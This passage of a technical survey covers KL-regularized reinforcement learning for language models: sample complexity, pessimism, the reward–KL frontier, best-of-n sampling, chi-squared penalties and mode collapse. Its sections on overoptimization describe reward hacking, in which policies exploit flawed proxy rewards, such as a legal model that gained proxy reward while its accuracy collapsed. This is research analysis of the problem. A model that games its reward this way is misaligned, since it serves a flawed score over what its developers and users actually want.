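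The KL penalty limits the harm from small errors in those estimates. If the learner uses estimated rewards r̂ in the formula for the target, the shortfall for small errors is about Var(r̂ − R)/(2β), with the variance taken over the target's responses. Halving the errors cuts the shortfall to a quarter. Errors typically shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/(βn), and reaching a shortfall of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε). Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner choose the wrong action every time. The shortfall then shrinks only like 1/√n, and the required number of samples grows like 1/ε².

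Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that the 1/ε rate requires good coverage only of the optimal policy, not of every policy the learner might consider. They also prove that the sample size must grow in proportion to C in the worst case. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then establish the rate almost completely for problems small enough to list every action. With S contexts and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst case requires

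n ≈ S · A · C / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

If the acceptable shortfall ε is smaller than β, the number of samples grows like 1/ε. If ε is larger than β, the KL penalty is too weak to help, and the number of samples grows like 1/ε², as in ordinary reward maximization.

The dependence on C comes from the choice of penalty. Zhao and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence and other penalties with similar curvature need no coverage condition. Under the chi-squared penalty, the optimum can increase a response's probability only by a factor that grows linearly in 1/β, instead of exponentially. This optimum differs from p*. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains a 1/ε rate for the penalty KL(p_ref‖p_θ), which GRPO's k3 loss applies in effect.

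### Pessimism

The algorithms behind the results for the KL penalty are pessimistic, which means that they lower each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. Ji and colleagues use

r̂ = (average observed reward) − √( 4 log(2SA/δ)/N )

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that context and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

An example with one prompt shows why this helps. The reference model gives a main response half the time and splits the other half equally among 1,000 rare responses. The main response succeeds 75% of the time, and each rare response succeeds 50% of the time. In 2,000 samples, each rare response appears about once on average, and about 24% of the rare responses appear and succeed every time. At β = 0.1, the exponential magnifies the effect of these chance successes, and a learner that uses the average rewards without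 correction gives the rare responses three quarters of the probability. With δ = 0.05, the pessimistic formula subtracts about 0.2 from the main response's average reward and about 6.5 from the average reward of a response seen once.

| Policy | Probability of rare responses | Expected reward | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Fitted to average rewards | 75% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
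| Pessimistic | about 0% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| True optimum | 8% | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The example simplifies one that Liu uses to prove a general result. At small β, if the number of rare actions grows in proportion to the data, the learner without pessimism keeps losing a fixed fraction of the achievable return, while the pessimistic learner's loss approaches zero.

Pessimism isn't always necessary. Ji and colleagues cite a guarantee for learning without it, but the guarantee includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In a simulation Liu ran at a very large β, the learner without pessimism lost less than both pessimistic versions. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is needed at large temperatures.

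Weighted fine-tuning has no such correction, so it treats a reward that is high by chance as a truly high one. When a program checks answers against a fixed solution, the reward has no noise, and one sample is enough to determine it. The remaining difficulty is that some responses are missing from the data.

### Random transitions

Liu extends the theory to tasks with several steps and unknown random transitions. Each step earns at most 1, H is the effective number of steps, and K is the number of combinations of state and action. C now compares how often the optimal policy and the data visit each combination. For small ε, any method needs on the order of

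n ≈ K · C · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

samples on some problems. For data whose distribution over the combinations is fixed in advance, a pessimistic algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors, provided β is at least 1.4H. This is a strong penalty, since the largest possible return is H, and it keeps every action's probability within a factor of about two of the reference. DRIFT's β was only a tenth of the largest return. For smaller β, Liu's general guarantee grows with H⁴ instead.

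Randomness also removes the limit of exp(H/β) on C. A favourable action may be available again at each step, so the probability ratios can multiply. If the optimum takes an action 60% of the time and the reference takes it 50%, ten such choices in a row are 6.2 times as probable under the optimum.

Liu proves a weaker form of coverage that survives. Any set of trajectories with probability p under the optimum has a probability of at least

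exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference policy. At β = 6H, an event with a probability of 10% under the optimum has a probability of at least 0.6% under the reference. At β = H, the guaranteed minimum is only about 6 in a billion. For β of at least 1.4H, this is enough to learn from the reference policy's data without assuming anything else about coverage. But the constants are very large. At the sample sizes in Liu's simulations, the guaranteed loss is greater than the loss from simply keeping the reference policy.

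### Neural networks

The tabular formulas treat every response as a separate quantity to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so these formulas give no usable estimate of how much data a language model needs. A neural network needs far less data because what it learns about one response carries over to similar ones.

Zhao and colleagues' analysis allows for this by replacing the number of responses with the size of the class of reward functions that the learner considers. Its upper bound also replaces C with a measure of how much two reward functions can differ on the optimal policy's responses when they match on the data. The analysis assumes that the class contains the true reward, and only heuristic approximations of the measure exist for neural networks.

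The theorems also assume that the learner can output the policy p_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z exactly. Weighted fine-tuning is meant to produce such a policy, but the theorems don't account for the errors that training introduces.

### Collecting new trajectories in rounds

A developer can make the weights more equal by collecting new trajectories from the improved model after each round. As described earlier, t rounds at temperature β have the same target as one round at β/t, so five rounds at β = 0.5 have the same target as one at β = 0.1. In the four-trajectory example, the single round has an effective sample size of 10% of its data. If each of the five rounds reaches its optimum, their effective sample sizes are 56%, 68%, 85%, 94% and 98%. τ₄ also becomes easier to find, because its share of the data rises from 1% in the first round to 3% in the second and 7% in the third.

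Even with multiple rounds, the model must sample a rare success before reweighting can make it more probable. If all the samples for a prompt fail, the weights contain no information about how to pass it, and progress on that prompt depends on what the model learns from other prompts. Errors also carry over, since a trajectory that wrongly becomes less probable in one round is less likely to appear in the next round's data.

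The reference moves with each round, so a developer who wants the target for β can plan t rounds at temperature tβ and then stop. Alternatively, including the factor p_ref/μ in the weights keeps the original target. The weights then approach 1 as the model approaches that target, although small errors per token can still compound.

Mu and colleagues tested one refresh with Qwen2.5-3B by training for 100 updates, generating new trajectories with the resulting model, and training on those for another 100. The average over six benchmarks was 61.2, compared with 60.5 for 200 updates on the original trajectories, and accuracy on MATH500 was 59.6%, compared with 58.2%. This is weak evidence that refreshing helps, since the 0.7-point gain in the average is about one standard error. The gain may also not come from better coverage. Unless the new weights include p_ref/μ, the second half of training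 targets a lower temperature, which could raise accuracy by itself.

### Training longer on the same data

Because generating trajectories is expensive, a developer may prefer to make more updates on stored ones. Extra passes can extract more from the data, but they don't increase its effective sample size or add missing trajectories.

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Nanbeige4-3B, by making many updates on a fixed batch of responses to 1,000 prompts. Fully exploiting the batch typically took dozens of updates, whereas online methods often make about four before sampling again. Performance then levelled off while the policy kept moving away from its starting point. Its outputs became much less random, and late in training the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses could fall sharply. Tightening the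 KL constraint lowered the best performance without solving the problem.

One of the two losses in these experiments encourages such drift. It trains the log-ratio to classify responses as correct or incorrect, so the loss keeps decreasing as log-ratios rise for correct responses and fall for incorrect ones. Weighted fine-tuning and regression have finite targets and may drift less, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

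Their remedy is to use the heavily trained policy as a teacher. Each token gets a reward of log(p_e/p_old), where p_e is its probability under the teacher and p_old its probability under the old policy, which generated the data. They then train the old policy on these rewards with PPO-style clipping. The resulting model performed as well as the teacher or better, with a much smaller KL divergence from the old policy. This means that much of the teacher's drift had not improved its performance.

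## The trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model

Lowering β raises the expected return of p* and moves p* further from the reference model. Plotting the expected return of p* against KL(p*‖p_ref) for every β gives a curve called the reward–KL frontier. No policy lies above this curve, because p* has the highest expected return of any policy no further from the reference model.

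### The shape of the frontier

Let λ = 1/β, so that Z = E[exp(λR)] under the reference model. Differentiating log Z once and then again gives

d(log Z)/dλ = E_{p*}[R]

dE_{p*}[R]/dλ = Var_{p*}(R)

Each derivative of Z with respect to 1/β multiplies the term inside the average by R, and dividing by Z turns an average over the reference model into an average over p*. The expected return therefore rises as β falls, at a rate set by the variance of the return under p*. Once nearly all the probability is on trajectories with the highest return, that variance is close to zero, and lowering β further barely increases the expected return.

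The KL divergence equals λE_{p*}[R] − log Z, and its derivative is λ · Var_{p*}(R). Dividing one derivative by the other gives the slope of the frontier:

dE_{p*}[R]/dKL = 1/λ = β

At β = 0.1, a small move away from the reference model raises the expected return by about 0.1 per nat. The curve of expected return against KL divergence flattens because β falls as the policy moves further from the reference. In the four-trajectory example, the first 0.30 nats raise the expected return by 0.28, and the next 1.88 nats raise it by only 0.46.

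Close to the reference model, the gain is about λσ² and the KL divergence is about λ²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the return under the reference model. Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ σ · √(2 · KL)

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. In the example σ is 0.335, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.26 at 0.30 nats, close to the true 0.28. If returns follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact at any distance, because reweighting shifts the distribution without changing its spread.

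Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can improve on the reference model's expected return by more than σ√(2 · KL) if the returns under the reference model are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Here σ is the standard deviation of the normal distribution that bounds the tails, and it can exceed the standard deviation of the returns. With somewhat heavier tails, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL divergence.

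Bai and colleagues had found the square-root pattern empirically in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they plotted the reward model's score against √KL during training, the curves were roughly straight, and roughly parallel for models of different sizes. They reasoned that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They concluded that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes. The straight lines are weak evidence for this, since normally distributed returns produce them at any distance from the reference model. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound, which Mroueh's theorem supports.

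This accounts for part of the pattern that Korbak and colleagues could not explain. The rest depends on how closely real training follows the frontier, and training can be erratic. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and compared the final policies, reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, but every answer takes n times as much compute.

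Its KL divergence follows from the rank of the chosen response. Let u be a response's quantile among the reference model's responses. For that response to win, the other n − 1 samples must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1) if no responses tie. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers long treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely responses and one is better, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples and rewards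 do not tie. With pass/fail rewards it can be far too high, because the divergence cannot exceed −log ρ, where ρ is the reference model's pass rate.

Best-of-n comes close to the frontier. The table compares the two for normally distributed returns, with gains in units of σ.

| n | KL, nats | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
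| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The same formula limits weighted fine-tuning on stored data. As β falls, a prompt with 16 stored trajectories contributes mainly its best one, which is a best-of-16 sample. Averaged over possible data sets, the distribution that the model imitates is then at most 1.84 nats from the reference model, however small β is. (A model that memorizes its particular trajectories can end up much further away.)

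### When the reward is a proxy

So far the return has been what the designers want. Usually it is a proxy reward, such as a reward model's score, and the true reward V differs from it. Training then produces the target for the proxy R̂, and the true reward changes along that path according to

dE_{p*}[V]/dλ = Cov_{p*}(V, R̂)

As β falls, the true reward rises as long as its covariance with the proxy reward is positive under the current target. If the covariance turns negative, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

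Suppose the proxy in the four-trajectory example gives τ₄ a return of 1.5, although τ₄ is worthless, and gives the other three trajectories their correct returns.

| β | Proxy reward | True reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ (reference model) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 0.06 | 4.25 |

The error does little harm when β is large, because the reference model produces τ₄ only 1% of the time. But at β = 0.1, τ₄ has 94% of the probability. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell that β = 0.31 was the best choice.

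*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar case, in which the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. In a second case, the proxy overrates a response that is already common, and even a much less flexible way of changing the policy reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 with a true reward of only 0.04. A KL penalty gives little protection against this kind of error, because the policy can exploit the error without moving far from the reference model.

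Random errors alone don't cause overoptimization. If the proxy equals V plus an error that is independent of V under the reference model, then exp(R̂/β) splits into a factor for V and a factor for the error. Provided Z(x) is finite, the expected true reward at a given β is therefore the same as if the proxy were V itself. The errors only increase the KL, because the policy also shifts towards responses with favourable errors. If V and the error are normal with equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward at every β. The true reward can fall only if the errors are related to quality, as they are when a reward model overrates a particular kind of bad answer.

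### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human judgments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from these labels, and the team then optimized policies against the proxies. The large model's score, which they called the gold reward, first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and constants a and b fitted to each setting, it followed

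best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b). The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

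Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence from the reference model than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimized a reward, since some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but its gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. This is consistent with the theory, since the penalty moves a policy towards the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, and a response with a higher proxy reward is not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

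Methods without a separate reward model behave similarly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO-family methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) models proxy rewards that are wrong about different parts of the quality range. When the errors are among the highest-scoring responses, the policy can look acceptable at small KL, but its win rate collapses as KL grows. The target policy concentrates on those responses, so the proxy's accuracy on them matters most. *APLOT* (2025) reports that a different way of training the reward model kept the gold score rising over the whole range of a best-of-n test. Such tests cover only modest distances from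 the reference model, so they are weaker evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

Overoptimization can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO against a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was only 0.007. If that were the KL between whole responses, accuracy could have changed by at most √(KL/2), or 6 percentage points, so the logged figure is probably an average per token. Over 300 tokens, it would add up to about 2 nats. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 points, and the answers were 86 words longer and full of legal phrasing.

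The evidence on whether a penalty helps is mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried coefficients from 0 to 0.2 for two small models and selected 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other, which suggests some penalty helped both.

How far a policy can safely move from the reference model also depends on the proxy's training data, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets. For small moves, the covariance formula gives a true gain of about c · σ_V · √(2 · KL), where σ_V is the spread of the true reward under the reference model and c is its correlation with the proxy. A developer could estimate σ_V and c before any training from human ratings of the reference model's responses. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from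 Repeated Ratings* (2026) studies how to forecast the human-rated gain.

Another approach is to keep correcting the proxy reward model. Bai and colleagues collected new human comparisons of responses from their latest policies, retrained the reward model on them and trained a new policy. In a controlled test with data sets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the updated data.

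### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are extreme enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the average proxy reward under the reference model is finite, a policy can combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

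The construction slightly raises the probability of very high rewards. Suppose that under the reference model, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for t above 1, so its average is 1.5. The reference model produces a response with a reward above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A policy that produces such responses once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise copies the reference model, has an average proxy reward of about 16.5 and a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.02 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

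The other 99.9% or more of the policy's responses are as good as before. If the true reward has light tails, its average can barely change at such a small divergence, so nearly all the gain is error. Z(x) is infinite at every β, so p* does not exist and the penalized score has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist and score well, but it does not show that training finds them. It assumes deterministic feedback and a return that depends only on the finished text, which fits ordinary RLHF, but it does not assume that the errors are independent of the true reward. A bounded reward, such as pass/fail, rules out this failure, though the example with τ₄ shows that bounded rewards can still be overoptimized.

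Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward V, the expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This requires tails lighter than every exponential, since with exponential tails Z(x) becomes infinite once β is small enough. The result can also fail without independence. They describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 where V lies between −1 and 1 and no error elsewhere. Strong optimization then favours mediocre responses with large errors, and the expected true reward levels off at 1 (they give the limit as 0), although V is unbounded.

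To see whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails, they examined Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.03.

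These tests suggest that the two models don't meet the theorem's main condition, but the evidence is limited. 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about events with a probability of one in a trillion, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't show that errors are independent of quality. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that errors depend on quality, which is how Kwa and colleagues explain why those experiments differ from their own positive result.

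### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a reward model can be trusted. They propose the chi-squared divergence instead:

D(p_θ‖p_ref) = ½ · E[ (p_θ(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) − 1)² ], with τ drawn from p_ref(·|x)

Suppose the reference model produces a response one time in a million, and the fine-tuned policy produces it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence is 50.

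The argument starts from the reward model's training data. If the data come from the reference model, the average squared error ε² may be small on that model's responses but large on rare ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under a new policy is at most

ε · √(1 + 2D(p_θ‖p_ref))

The chi-squared divergence thus limits how much less accurate the reward model can become when the policy changes, so penalizing this divergence is a form of pessimism. The KL divergence gives no such limit, as the example with heavy tails shows. The chi-squared inequality also limits the gain in proxy reward to σ√(2D), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model. In the heavy-tailed example, the variance is finite and the first policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000, so the chi-squared penalty prevents the failure.

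Huang and colleagues combine the KL and chi-squared penalties because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, and the optimum then no longer satisfies the equation that DPO-style training needs. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio log r with r + log r, where r = p_θ/p_ref. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + 1/β, up to a constant factor. At β = 0.1, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

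An example shows the difference between the KL penalty and the combined penalty. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and all other responses have a reward of 0. If each rare response has a probability of one in 2,000, a set of 1,000 pairs contains neither of them about 14% of the time. The learner then has no data to distinguish the two and may swap their rewards. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the probability, and the average true reward is 0.02. With the combined penalty, that response gets 0.5% and the average is 0.50.

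This comparison overstates the difference, because raising β to 0.15 brings the KL policy's average to 0.47. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no β works well for DPO. They also prove that χPO's shortfall against any other policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover the worst-covered policy the learner might consider.

The guarantee covers errors caused by too little data, so it doesn't help when labelers consistently prefer the wrong answers. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimum. Because r is a product over all tokens, it can be enormous for long responses, so χPO clips the terms that contain it.

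### Training without a penalty

Many developers have weakened or removed the penalty. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from a policy's reward. In their reward model, a difference of 0.1 points between two responses corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time.

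*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists several works from 2025 that improved performance with β = 0 (no KL penalty), and describes this as a common choice when a program can check the answers. The penalty has mostly been of interest when the reward can be hacked, although some large training recipes for reasoning models keep it. DAPO omits the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Omitting it also means that no reference model has to run during training.

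Mittal and colleagues tested the effect of β on mathematics problems, penalizing distance from a sharpened version of the starting model. On MATH-500, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy and more stable training. With no penalty, Qwen2.5-3B reached 66.9% and stayed there. They then replaced the correctness reward with the starting model's own log-probability for the response, still without a penalty. Accuracy peaked at 63.5% and fell to 19.6% by the end, because the policy had learned to write short responses, which score higher under this reward. The training method was the same, so the difference in accuracy came from the quality of the reward.

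The age of the samples matters too, since Shah and colleagues' runs without a penalty were unstable on samples from an older policy.

Weighted fine-tuning can't simply drop β, because β determines the weights, and a smaller β needs more data.

### KL and forgetting

A penalty may still be worthwhile when the reward is perfect, because training on one task can damage a model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. Models that stayed closer to their starting point, measured by KL on the new task, forgot less of what they could do before. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar new-task performance. The paper argues that training on the policy's own samples favors solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty.

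This helps explain how developers can omit the penalty without obvious harm. It doesn't show that adding one would reduce forgetting further. A penalty computed on mathematics prompts constrains how the model answers those prompts, and affects its other abilities only through the parameters they share.

The finding also matters for choosing offline data. The filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy that always passes, and training on the reference model's own successes leads towards it. Training on successful answers from people or a stronger model can lead to a policy that is just as accurate but much further from the reference model. If distance predicts forgetting here too, weighted fine-tuning on the model's own trajectories should preserve more of its abilities than imitating better-written solutions from elsewhere.

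## What happens to the diversity of answers

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with maintaining the "fluency and diversity" of the original model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalized objective often has an optimum with little diversity, so even perfect training would lose diversity. Both claims can be traced to the same formula.

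### The ratio of two answers

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, dividing one target probability by the other cancels Z(x):

p*(a|x)/p*(b|x) = ( p_ref(a|x)/p_ref(b|x) ) · exp( (R(a) − R(b))/β )

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the reference model at every β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time, by a rare method 0.2% of the time, and otherwise fails. As β approaches zero, the target probabilities approach about 99% for the common method and 1% for the rare one. The rare method is then about five times as probable as in the reference model, but it has only about a 15% chance of appearing in 16 attempts. The common method remains 100 times as probable as the rare one at every β.

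If the rewards differ, a small β turns a small difference into a huge ratio. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. Reward models seldom give two good answers the same score, so at that β the target puts almost all its probability on the top-scoring answer.

When the answer with the higher reward is also the rarer one, the two factors pull in opposite directions. They balance at

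β = (R(b) − R(a)) / log( p_ref(a|x)/p_ref(b|x) )

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small policy that chooses among 100 tokens. One good token had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the first was 6.7 times as probable under the reference. According to the formula, the two are equally probable at β = 0.132, and in their runs the preferred token did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.05, the second token is 22 times as probable as the first in the target distribution. A single β can make one such pair equally probable, but generally not a whole set of good answers with different rewards and reference probabilities.

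The two claims use different standards. Korbak and colleagues compare the penalized optimum with the optimum of pure reward maximization, which need not keep any variety. The penalty helps by comparison, because it determines the proportions among equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every high-reward answer has a high probability. Some won't if the reference model strongly prefers one of them, or if β is small and their rewards differ slightly.

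### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead

Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering. These labels fit models too simple to match their target. The model in the earlier example always used the same variable name under the reverse KL and used both names under the forward KL. If the policy can match p*, the choice of divergence affects only how the policy approaches p*.

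Changing the penalty, by contrast, changes the target, because the penalty is part of the objective. With KL(p_ref‖p_θ) as the penalty, the optimum is β · p_ref(τ|x)/(λ − R(τ)), as described earlier. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the probability again concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, either penalty could produce one peak or two, depending on β.

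They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target, so intuitions about fitting by forward KL don't carry over. The penalty does not apply to text that the reference model can never produce. If such text has a higher reward than anything the reference model can write, the optimum may assign it some probability, which the usual penalty rules out.

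In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see the divergence as a neglected way to limit the loss of diversity. They observe that training with pass/fail rewards often raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers accuracy over several attempts. The exact target cannot show this pattern, because it never makes a correct answer less probable than the reference model does, so the cause must be how training approaches the target or how the model generalizes to new problems. A different divergence could help with either.

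### Rescaling the rewards of good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the rewards until the good answers balance. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R̄(y) = R(z) + β · log( p_ref(z|x)/p_ref(y|x) )

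and the other answers keep their rewards. Putting R̄ into the formula for the target cancels p_ref(y|x), so all good answers become equally probable. In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.1, with a threshold of 1, τ₃ is the anchor and the return of τ₄ rises from 1 to 1.22. Each then has a probability of 49%, compared with 88% and 10% under p*.

A drawback of the bonus is that it removes the advantage the penalty gives to familiar text among answers above the threshold. If τ₄ passed only because of a mistake in the checker, MARA would raise its share from 10% to 49%. The target also gives equal probability to each accepted text, not to each distinct idea. Since there are far more long texts than short ones, an exact optimum could favour long-winded answers.

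In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward if the format was right. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The ordinary runs collapse further than the ratio formula predicts. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the starting model's ratio, and a run that settles on 2 has moved away from the target. The shape of p* therefore can't fully explain the collapse, although the experiment does show that MARA helps.

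A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts using a reward model and tested it on prompts that invite varied answers. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. A different reward model scored the test answers. "Distinct answers" estimates how many of ten responses to a prompt differ in substance.

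| Training | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, KL(p_ref‖p_θ) penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. With the usual penalty, MARA's lead over RLOO in distinct answers is within the noise. With the other penalty, the lead is about twice the standard error of the difference. Semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, fell in every trained model, including those trained with MARA.

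The third test used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct molecules above the reward thresholds than REINVENT, an established method. In one task, for example, MARA found 6,834 and REINVENT found 6,569. Only some of these gains were statistically significant, and with a different scaling of the reward, MARA found slightly fewer molecules in two comparisons. MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure than REINVENT's. At the lower threshold of the first task, one measure of structural variety was 59 for MARA and 67 for REINVENT.

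### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected return itself. They analyse a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, such as final answers, with a separate parameter for each. Under exact gradient ascent on the expected return, the ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

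d/dt log( p(a)/p(b) ) = p(a) · A(a) − p(b) · A(b)

where A is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Because each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster.

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a wrong answer 70%. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the correct answers grows from 2 to 1 at the start to 5 to 1 when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to 14 to 1 at 99%. The objective rewards both correct answers equally, so this drift comes entirely from the path that gradient ascent takes.

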